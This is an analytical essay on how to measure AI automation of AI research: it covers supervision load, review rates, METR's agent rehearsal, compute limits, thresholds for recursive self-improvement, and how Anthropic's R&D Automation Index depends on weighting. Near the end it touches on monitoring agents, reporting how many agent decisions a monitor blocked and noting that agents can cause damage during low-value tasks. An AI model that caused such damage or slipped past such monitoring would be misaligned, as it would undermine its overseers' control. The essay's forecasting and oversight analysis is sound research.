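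The lower limit is also less certain than it looks, because agents may write more lines for the same functionality. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.83, the middle estimate in Kwa's note, Anthropic's code grew 4.4 times after correcting for the extra lines. An elasticity of 0.4 then implies a twelvefold speedup and 18% of time on code, which passes both of Kwa's tests.

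A second version of the model separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. In one case, people used to divide their coding time equally between the two, and AI now makes low-stakes coding about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Kwa assumes that the elasticity between them is 0.5 and that total coding time doesn't change. By his formula, low-stakes code falls from 50% to 26% of coding time. A timesheet with a single heading for coding would not show that people had moved about a quarter of their coding time to high-stakes code.

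When people choose among similar tickets, they seem to move toward what agents do well. METR (2026) reports that some developers in its follow-up trial attempted different types of task with agents, "leaning on the strengths of AI". Swapping one ticket for another is much easier than making up for a bad design decision with more code. That probably explains some of the gap between Kwa's lower limit and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated between code and the effort of the next stage of production. The elasticity is likely to be higher when the kinds of work compared are narrower, so a number estimated for all coding shouldn't go into a formula about unit tests.

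Human-only work will also shrink as agents improve. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of automated research, research tasks are complements, and the share that only humans can do falls by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in technology. The model assumes that the AI developer reassigns people to get the most research done. In practice, reassignment takes time, and the freed hours may already be committed to looking after the agents.

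### The work of supervising agents

Old tickets rarely list the work of supervising an agent, which includes writing a specification precise enough for it to follow, watching a long run, checking the result and maintaining code that nobody on the team wrote. Engineers who wrote their own code didn't need a ticket for understanding it. Colleagues reviewed each other's code, but if anyone recorded those hours, they usually went on the author's ticket.

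Suppose that in the invented week, people spend 15 hours supervising the new code and tests and six hours on the three returned tasks. That leaves 79 hours for debugging and design, up from 50. The other 21 hours go to a kind of work that has no weight in the historical record.

One company's records show how fast the demand for review can grow. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, with no limit on spending on the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

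Not all of that is due to AI. Comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues put the effect at 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average adoption effects of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The company was also close to an ideal case for AI tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

The extra pull requests were larger than the old ones, and disproportionately features and bug fixes. Some of the time for them came from working more days, with the average developer active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1. Managers gained the most from adopting AI, about 86% compared with 27% for junior engineers, apparently because managers who had shipped little code started coding again. Coding had been such a small share of their work that the elasticity formula would have been little help in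 predicting this shift.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and dealt with the extra load mostly by approving twice as many without comment.

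The company's people did not spend all their freed time on review, although there was more to review. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number with a written human review rose by roughly two-thirds. Merge rates, reverts and follow-up fixes barely changed. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that surface later and code that becomes hard to maintain. A forecast of the work mix that assumed people would check everything agents write would have badly overestimated review at this company.

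Public code shows the same tendency less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organizations on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that had held since early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, from an already low 50% or so before agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these received even less scrutiny than the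 core members' changes.

Teams therefore partly decide how much time they spend supervising agents. A careful team and a hurried one could give agents the same tasks and record very different hours, and we couldn't tell from either timesheet how much checking the work needed.

### METR's rehearsal with faster agents

METR tried a more extreme version of this in March 2026. In a two-hour exercise, three of its researchers played themselves at work, pretending to have agents that could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 200 hours. METR expected such agents in 12 to 18 months. In the game, the rest of the world stayed as it was in February 2026. Kwa ran the game and decided how well the imaginary agents did on tasks that are hard to verify, while the players recorded their own and their agents' actions hour by hour in a spreadsheet.

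Most participants guessed that they worked three to five times as fast during the simulated two days as they would have with the real agents of the time. Kwa warns against relying much on this estimate because optimism may have inflated it. The estimate also comes from three people and two imagined days, so the description of how they spent their time is more useful.

Nobody had time to develop an idea before an agent implemented it. People spent their time understanding results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and checking them when it was near the limit. They also had to plan their projects so that agents had long, well-defined jobs to do overnight. One player realized on the second day that he was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Cunningham, who also played, spent his time writing down goals and commenting on drafts, and compared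 the job to running a research lab. He thought junior people would struggle to contribute.

Kwa also sketched a future research project. An agent writes the code for an evaluation in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But running the evaluation takes five days, waiting for access to an unreleased model takes 10, and the AI company needs 14 days to review the findings before publication. The project takes about 42 days, including roughly eight hours of agent work.

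Hours are a poor weight for a project like this. Past tickets would give the evaluation code a large weight, and automating it saves someone two weeks of work. The company's review would get almost no weight because METR staff spend almost no hours on it, yet it takes up a third of the project's calendar time. Freed time can't shorten the review, but people can run several projects at once, and Kwa expects them to do so until switching between projects becomes too inefficient.

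Cunningham thought agents could ease some of these bottlenecks by predicting reviewers' comments and the results of surveys and benchmarks. A researcher could then improve a draft before sending it out, and perhaps need fewer rounds of review. Agent work would replace some of the waiting, but only if the predictions were good, which the exercise couldn't test.

### When people have ideas but not chips

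People with more time can think up more experiments, but experiments need compute, and some tasks are already skipped for lack of it. Agents use compute too. OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every human workday, and in July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Whether labor can replace compute in AI research again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between labor and research compute. A researcher with more time may design better experiments and need fewer of them. But if every idea eventually needs a large test run, more labor soon stops helping. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 company-years of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute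 became much cheaper relative to wages. The more strongly a company responds by buying compute instead of hiring, the higher the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways:

- With research compute measured as raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, so compute and labor are good substitutes.
- With research compute measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and labor perfect complements.

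The results differ because raw computing power became cheaper, while frontier models grew so fast that one experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. If labor and compute had equal weights in the formula, ten times as much labor with the same compute would multiply research effort by 4.6 at an elasticity of 2.58, but would not raise it at all at an elasticity of zero.

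Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, although they describe the results as similar. The estimate near zero is weaker still because, lacking data on research compute, they assumed that every company used one-third as much for research as for training in every year. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Epoch AI has estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

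*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies randomly give teams different amounts of labor and compute. To save money, the companies could use agents in place of the extra people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

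### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If freed time and cheap agent labor produce better AI, that AI frees still more time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: how strongly algorithms improve with research effort, how strongly research effort rises with AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities rise with better algorithms. A shortage of compute, or of people to do the work only humans can do, lowers the second number because better AI then adds less to research effort.

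They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first number at 1 and the last at 6.5, so the condition is met if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the productivity gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive gain from AI in engineering. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, as they reported, the gain is about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

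The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work. With Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for the exponent on labor, the 9% becomes about 5%. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the same paper lists an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7% if research effort grew no faster than assumed, but 5% would still be below it.

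But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, or about 10% after allowing for labor's exponent. That would still be below the 15% threshold but above the 7% one.

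## What "share of AI development automated" can mean

Estimates like the fourfold gain at Anthropic measure speed. Companies and forecasters also talk about the share of AI development that AI does, and that share depends heavily on the unit used to count the work. For the invented team, the share can be 9%, 44%, 50% or 67% in the same week.

### One week in four units

In the old week, people spent 50 hours on new code and tests and 50 hours on debugging and design. Agents now write all the new code and tests, and also do 150 human-equivalent hours of returned work, such as extra ablations and small tools. People have moved their 50 freed hours to debugging and design, where they now spend all 100 hours.

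In this example, an hour of people's work counts as one unit of cost and one unit of value. The assumptions are that returned work is worth a fifth of its human labor cost, that agents cost 5% as much as people for the same work and, for now, that agents need no supervision.

| Work | Hours in the old mix | Human-equivalent hours in the new mix | Value | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tests (agents) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
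| Returned work (agents) | 0 | 150 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Debugging and design (people) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 180 | 110 |
| Agents' share | 50/100 = 50% | 200/300 = 67% | 80/180 = 44% | 10/110 = 9% |

Agents do 50% of the work, measured by hours in the old work mix. The old tickets contain no returned work, so adding that work doesn't change the share. This measure is useful to a manager who wants to compare this year's agents with last year's on the same tasks, or to know how many of the old hours people no longer have to work.

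By human-equivalent hours in the new mix, agents do 67%. The team would need three times as many people to produce the same things by hand. It would never hire them, since the returned work is worth so much less than the labor, so the 67% is a measure of volume. If agents take over a fraction $a$ of the old hours and add returned work equal to $r$ times the old hours, while people keep working full time, this share is

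$$\frac{a + r}{1 + a + r}$$

Here $a$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1.5. As $r$ grows, the share approaches 100%, even if agents never learn to debug or design anything.

By value, agents contribute 44%. The week is worth 1.8 times the old one, less than the uplift of 2 on the old list, because this team has no use for twice as much of its ordinary code. Without agents, the team would go back to a week worth 100 and lose 80 of its 180, which is also 44%. The share and the loss match only because we assumed that extra debugging and design are worth as much as the first 50 hours. If the extra hours are worth half as much, the week is worth 155. The agents' share then rises to 52%, although they do the same work, and the team would lose only 35% of the week's value without them.

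Agents account for 9% of the money spent. This figure is useful for budgeting. If the price of agents rose by 10%, the team's bill would rise by about 0.9%. It is a poor guide to how much agents do, because if their price halved and they did the same work, their share would fall to about 5%. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking a related number, the share of research and development spending that goes to capital rather than labor. Agents can also cost far more than the invented 5%. The median OpenAI researcher used roughly $600 of AI a day in late August, so if eight hours of the researcher's time cost $1,200, AI made up a third of the total.

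Supervision complicates these measures. At the rates we used earlier, people would spend 15 hours supervising the code and tests and another 15 supervising the returned work, leaving 70 hours for debugging and design. We don't count the 30 hours of supervision as work done, because they wouldn't be needed if people did everything by hand. Agents then do 200 of 270 human-equivalent hours, or 74%, and contribute 53% of the value. Both shares are higher than before even though the team gets less done, because supervision leaves people less time for their own work. Agents still account for 9% of the money spent if we charge supervision to people, but 36% if we charge it to the agents.

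Writers can easily switch units without noticing. In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic considers a case in which setting direction is only a "single-digit fraction of work" but takes up most of people's time, while Claude does everything else. If work were measured in people's hours, setting direction would be most of it, so the fraction must refer to tasks, human-equivalent hours or something similar.

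### Shares of AI-written code

The best-known shares are simpler and compare one amount of text with another. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. The invented team's figure would be close to 100%, since people write only the fixes from debugging, but its people are as busy as ever with work that produces little code.

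The amount of functionality in a line of code also depends on who writes it. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same functionality, the middle estimate in Kwa's note, then Claude writes about 69% of the functionality when it writes 80% of the lines.

A high share doesn't even imply that people write less code than they used to. Anthropic reports that output per engineer is eight times what it was in 2024. If people wrote 20% of that output, each engineer wrote 1.6 times the entire 2024 daily total per engineer. Claude's share would have to reach 87.5% before people wrote no more than the 2024 total. Going by these two figures alone, Claude could have added a lot of code without taking over any that people used to write. That is unlikely for the whole company, since one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Still, neither figure shows how much of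 the coding work of 2024 Claude now does.

Google's figures from 2024 show how much the denominator matters. In June, its engineers reported that AI completion supplied about half of code characters. They divided accepted AI characters by the total of accepted AI characters and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI is unlikely to have been doing less in October, so the two figures probably measure different things. Both date from when AI at Google mostly completed lines for people, so they are a poor guide to what agents do now.

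### Epoch AI's classification and levels

Code is only part of AI development, and Epoch AI's classification is meant to cover the rest. It divides the work into six categories, each with subcategories that contain tasks. "Run", for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the live service stable for users. O\*NET has nothing this specific. One of its tasks for computer and information research scientists is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

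Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each task:

| Level | Label | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
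| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and hopes that a better version could produce a trend to extrapolate, such as the fraction of tasks that AI has automated over time. Unlike a fraction of hours, a fraction of tasks depends on how finely somebody divides the work. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. The invented team has four kinds of work, and agents do two of them, or 50%. If somebody lists unit tests and integration tests separately, agents do three of five, or 60%, even though the week's work is the same.

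The list also describes how people do AI research today. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list based on human workflows would then miss the most important work. Returned work causes a milder version of the same problem. Extra ablations fit under an existing heading, but the team would have to measure its mix of work again to see that it now runs six times as many.

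### How Anthropic built its index

The 26% figure given earlier comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, the largest published application of these levels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute.

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gives the most detailed press account of the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

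In August 2026, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, at level 3 or higher for more than 90%, and at level 5 for none of it. Raj makes clear in *AI is now building AI* that the 90% includes the 26%. The share at exactly level 3 must therefore be between 64% and 74%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which sounds like two separate portions totaling more than 100%.

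That makes the 26% sensitive to the boundary between levels 3 and 4. A task adds its whole weight when it goes from a good 3 to a weak 4, but nothing when it goes from 0 to 3. A lot of work may have been close to that boundary, so the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August doesn't necessarily mean that Claude improved suddenly.

Errors in the ratings would have the same effect. If the Claude model doing the rating wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, the true level 4 share would be about 18% or 19%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

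The index also doesn't account for how much of each task Claude does. It gives full credit for level 4 tasks, although a person still supervises and corrects the work, and no credit for level 3 tasks, although Claude does large chunks of them. If level 3 tasks got half credit, the index would be between 58% and 63% instead of 26%.

Counting agents' running time would give an even higher share. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That is 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour workdays. Even if 5,000 people worked on AI development there, agents would account for about 95% of the combined hours. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would put the agents' share at 76%.

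### How the choice of weights would move the index

Press accounts of the index don't explain how Anthropic weights the tasks, whether the weights stay fixed from month to month, or how returned work counts. We can still calculate how much each choice could matter. If every sampled task counts equally, Claude leads 26 tasks in every 100. If we also apply the 27% estimate of returned work from Anthropic's staff survey, about seven of those 26 tasks would not have been done without Claude. The survey is a year older and covered all work with Claude, so this result is only an illustration.

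| Weighting | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 26% |
| Human-equivalent hours, if the tasks Claude leads are half as long as the others | 15% |
| Human-equivalent hours, if they are twice as long | 41% |
| Every task counts equally, without returned work | 20% |
| Value, if returned tasks are worth a fifth as much as the others | 22% |
| Work mix before agents | 26% |
| Money spent, if agents cost 5% as much as people | 2% |

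Because tasks vary in length, Claude's share of tasks can differ greatly from its share of hours. If Claude leads many short jobs, such as restarting a failed run, while people keep the projects that take weeks, a count of tasks would overstate its share of the hours. The count could also understate that share, since agents can now do jobs that would take a person a long time.

Without returned work, Claude leads 19 tasks that people used to do. Suppose all tasks take people equally long and the freed time went into the other 74. Before agents, the team would have done those 19 tasks and only 55 of the others, 74 in all, so Claude leads 19/74, or 26%, of the old mix. This share matches the starting figure because leaving out returned work lowers it about as much as moving people back to their old tasks raises it. If none of the 26 tasks were returned work, the share of the old mix would be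 35%, and if half were, it would be 18%.

Whether the weights stay fixed matters more the longer the index runs. Anthropic plans to publish it regularly, and an index with changing weights can rise while the agents stay the same. Suppose the invented team's agents take over the code and tests in March, but the team doesn't give them the 150 hours of returned work until June.

| Weights | March | June |
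|---|---|---|
| Hours in the old mix | 50% | 50% |
| Human-equivalent hours in each month's own mix | 33% | 67% |
| June's mix, counting work nobody did in March as not automated | 17% | 67% |

The agents gained no new abilities between March and June, so the share stays the same under the old mix, but it doubles or quadruples in the other two rows. These higher figures are accurate, since agents do more of the team's work in June, but anyone extrapolating from them would mistake a change in the team's requests for a change in what agents can do.

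Anthropic's July records would contain whatever people and agents did that month, so the sample seems to include returned work unless the company removed it. How Anthropic handled February is less clear. It may have used the July list for both dates, in which case it had to choose a level for tasks that nobody did in February. The starting figure is so close to zero that this choice can hardly have affected it, but the choice could matter a good deal in a comparison of August 2026 with a month in 2027.

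### Why a 26% share can go with a larger speedup

At Anthropic, the automated share and the speedup may differ greatly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's caveat that the true speedup could well be 1.3 or 3 times, and its judgment that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

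If so, AI must be speeding up people's work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress in capabilities comes from more training compute as well as from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
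2. Better algorithms need both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the uplift to labor has to be the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's guess for the uplift after several months of this is about 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. With Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for the labor exponent, the range in the second step would be 3.5 to 7.4. But her guess is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. Those reports probably have the same upward bias as the earlier surveys.

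Suppose the index weighted tasks by their hours in the old mix, and the tasks Claude leads took people no time at all. If the other 74% took as long as ever, uplift on the old list would be only 1.35 (1 divided by 0.74). For an uplift of 10, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. Most of the gain would therefore come from faster work on tasks that the 26% leaves out. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous contributions. The index is from August, and Claude may have led more of the work by October. But even if it led 50%, people would have to do the rest five times as fast to reach an uplift of 10.

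thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects the index to show Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. What this would mean depends on the unit. If the index is weighted by the old mix of tasks, a value near 100% would mean that people do almost none of the work they used to do. If it measures human-equivalent hours of the current mix, going from 26% to 95% requires the work that Claude leads to grow about 54-fold relative to everything else. Cheap returned work could supply much of that growth while people still worked full time on decisions that Claude couldn't make.

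METR saw data that would help settle which of these is happening, including Anthropic's headcount, its spending on agents over time, and surveys of uplift by team. Headcount and spending alone would allow a decent estimate of the share by money. However, METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on November 5, 2026 that the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks.

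## Whether historical weights put the future automated share too low

Historical weights give returned work no weight at all, although agents do nearly all of it. It seems to follow that a score based on old tickets puts the future automated share too low. The argument has four premises:

1. Records of past work contain only tasks that were worth their human cost.
2. Agents bring back a large amount of skipped work.
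3. AI does the returned work.
4. The automated share should count returned work.

All four premises are roughly true for some purposes, but they don't establish the conclusion because they leave out the time that agents free up. People may spend that time on work that old tickets also underweight.

### Whether past records leave out skipped work

Open tickets would be a poor stand-in for skipped work, even if a team estimated the hours for each one and added them to its weights. The cost of labor clearly explained only 11% of the refused GitHub issues that Curtis and colleagues examined. The backlog also leaves out ideas that nobody wrote down because they were obviously too expensive.

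The word "only" in the premise is too strong for another reason. An engineer may expect a bug to take five hours and end up spending thirty. If the fix was worth ten hours, the team would have skipped it had it known. The log still gives the bug thirty hours of weight, so jobs that overran count for more than jobs that went to plan. The argument still holds as long as a good deal of skipped work is missing from the log.

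The argument that historical weights put the future automated share too low is weaker for records made after agents arrived. Anthropic built its R&D index from work records of July 2026, which should already include the work that agents had brought back by then. Weights from that month miss only the work that returns later.

### How much work can come back

Anthropic's experience supports the objection that review limits how much work is returned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company called its shortage of code reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

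The limit on returned work depends on how much supervision it needs. In the invented week, agents free 50 hours and people spend 15 of them supervising the new code and tests. If returned work needs six minutes of supervision per human-equivalent hour, the remaining 35 hours are enough for 350 hours of it, or three and a half times the old week. If it needs 18 minutes, as the new code does, the limit is about 117 hours, which is still large. An hour spent on review can't go to debugging or design, so a shortage of reviewers also limits the growth of human-only work.

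A shortage of compute would affect tasks less evenly. Cunningham and colleagues list both the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI models among the inputs that could hold up AI research. Tests, documentation and dashboards need very little experiment compute, while ablations need a lot. So if chips are scarce, agents will probably bring back more of the software around experiments than experiments themselves. Freed researchers also want chips for their new ideas, so this shortage also limits both kinds of growth.

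A few very large projects can make returned work large relative to a team's output but small relative to the company's. The API fixes at Anthropic counted as about 8,000 human-equivalent hours. A team of 50 people works about 8,300 hours a month, so one such project would nearly double that month's output. At a company with 1,000 engineers, the same project would add about 5%.

### Whether AI does the returned work

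AI does the returned work almost by definition, because a returned task is one that became worthwhile only at the agent's price. The exception is skipped work that people do themselves once agents free up their time. If agents take over much of a team's work, an engineer with a spare week may finally do a refactor that agents can't do well enough. That refactor counts as human-only work, even though the team had skipped it too.

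AI can also make work possible without leading it. Cunningham lists fact checking, literature reviews and visualizations among the things he wouldn't spend time on without language models, but he presumably still asks the questions and judges the answers. Some of that work would be level 3 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person directs the work closely, and an index that counts only level 4 wouldn't count it as led by AI. Returned work of this kind would add to the total but not to the share that AI leads.

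### When old weights are too low

Whether the automated share rises depends on how much agents' work grows compared with people's work. The condition follows from simple arithmetic, with no data behind it. Count all work in human-equivalent hours, and let the old work mix add up to 1. Let $q$ be the automated share under historical weights, $r$ the amount of returned work and $g$ the growth in human-only work, with $r$ and $g$ as fractions of the old total. Assume that the team still does all of its old work, that agents do the whole of $q$ and $r$, and that people do everything else. The new share is then

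$$\frac{q + r}{1 + r + g}$$

This is greater than $q$ only if

$$r(1-q) > qg$$

Dividing both sides by $q(1-q)$ gives $r/q > g/(1-q)$. The left side is the proportional growth in agents' work, and the right side is the proportional growth in people's work. So historical weights put the future automated share too low if agents' work grows by a larger percentage than people's work, and too high if it grows by a smaller one.

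Suppose people keep working full time, agents need no supervision, and all the freed time goes to human-only work. Then $g$ equals $q$, and historical weights put the future automated share too low only if $r$ exceeds $q^2/(1-q)$. The table gives this threshold and the new share for several amounts of returned work.

| Share under old weights | No returned work | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 1.5 | $r$ = 5 | Threshold for $r$ |
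|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 41% | 63% | 84% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 85% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 44% | 57% | 70% | 85% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 49% | 59% | 71% | 86% | 18 |

If agents take over 20% of the old week, almost any returned work makes historical weights too low. If they take over 80%, the weights are too low only if agents bring back more than three times as much work as the team used to do in total. People are then free to do five times as much human-only work as before, so agents' work must grow fivefold to keep its 80% share.

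Historical weights can put the same team's automated share too low at first and too high later. When they put the invented team's automated share at 50%, agents had 150 hours of returned work and their actual share was 67%, so the weights were 17 points too low. Suppose people split their 100 hours of human-only work into 60 for debugging and 40 for design, and agents then learn to debug. People move all 100 hours to design. Agents now do 260 of 360 human-equivalent hours, or 72%, but historical weights put their share at 80%, which is 8 points too high.

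A team could also check this threshold with a survey. Under the same assumptions, historical weights understate the automated share exactly when returned work makes up more than a fraction $q$ of everything agents do. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. If that figure applied to work that agents do alone, and measured human-equivalent hours, historical weights would understate the share only while they put it below 27%. The figure is old and was probably too high when it was collected, but the fraction would have to exceed 80% today for historical weights to understate a share of 80%.

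### What theory predicts

Economic theory supports the argument more than this survey does. The threshold is the amount of extra agent work a team would have if it kept its old mix and did more of everything. At $q = 50\%$, people can do twice as much debugging and design, and a team that also wants twice as much code and tests needs $r = 0.5$. But agents have made code and tests cheaper, so we would expect the team to shift its mix toward them and exceed the threshold.

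The uplift inequality leads to the same result. When agents do some tasks entirely and leave the others untouched, the automated share is $1 - 1/U$, where $U$ is uplift, so an uplift of 2 on the old tasks means a share of 50%. The share is therefore higher on the new tasks than on the old ones whenever uplift is higher, as it is if people choose their tasks well and their objective scales in proportion to the work done.

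This holds even if extra code is a poor replacement for other work. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, the team produces 155 human-equivalent hours of code and tests, and 69 hours of debugging and design. Code and tests therefore rise from 50% of the work to 69%.

The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that a team wants proportionally more of every kind of work. A team that can do five times as much design work may not need five times as many tests, and probably can't do five times as many training runs without more chips. The higher the automated share, the less likely the old mix of work can be scaled up. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that do a fifth of the old work than for agents that do nearly all of it, the case forecasters of full automation care about most.

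### Supervision, assistance and delay

Supervision lowers the threshold, because people checking agents' work aren't doing more of their own. At the invented team's rates, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.32 when agents can do 50% of the old work, and from 3.2 to 1.6 when they can do 80%. If an analyst counts supervision as human work instead of leaving it out of the total, the thresholds return to 0.5 and 3.2.

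AI assistance raises the threshold. Suppose AI also lets the people on the invented team debug and design twice as fast, while they still lead the work. Their 100 hours now produce 200 human-equivalent hours, the same as the agents produce, and the agents' share drops from 67% to 50%. The weights from the old tickets would then be exactly right, although the team does four times as much as it used to. Assistance probably matters a great deal at Anthropic, where Claude was at level 3 for most of the work in August.

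If AI leads only a fraction $h$ of the returned work, the condition becomes $r(h-q) > qg$, so returned work can raise the share only if $h$ is greater than $q$. If agents led half of the invented team's 150 returned hours and people directed the other half closely, the agents' share would be 42% instead of 67%.

People take time to move to new work, while an agent can start on a previously skipped task the same day. Suppose agents do half the old work, so the old weights put the automated share at 50%, and also do skipped tasks equal to 30% of the old total. If human-only work has grown by only 10% of the old total, the automated share is 57%, and the old weights put it too low. Once people have put all their freed time into human-only work, the share falls to 44%, which is below the old estimate. A measurement taken soon after a team adopts agents could therefore suggest the wrong correction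 for later years.

### Whether the share should count returned work

The best objection to the argument is that a manager may want to know whether this year's agents could replace last year's staff. Returned work is irrelevant to that question, however much of it there is, because last year's staff didn't do it. For this question, the invented team's correct score is the historical 50%, not 67%.

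A forecaster of AI progress needs a different measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids task weights by calling AI research automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those made by human researchers at the same cost. By that definition, ablations that researchers used to skip and now run because agents are cheap matter only if they lead to improvements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that as AI replaces people on more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research process. Thirty cheap dashboards would raise the agents' share of human-equivalent hours without speeding up research much. The same paper warns that tasks that are hard to automate could become the bottleneck, and doing more of the previously skipped work would not remove it.

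Anyone monitoring the agents needs to count returned work, even when it is worth little, because an agent can do damage while building a dashboard that nobody much needs. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people.

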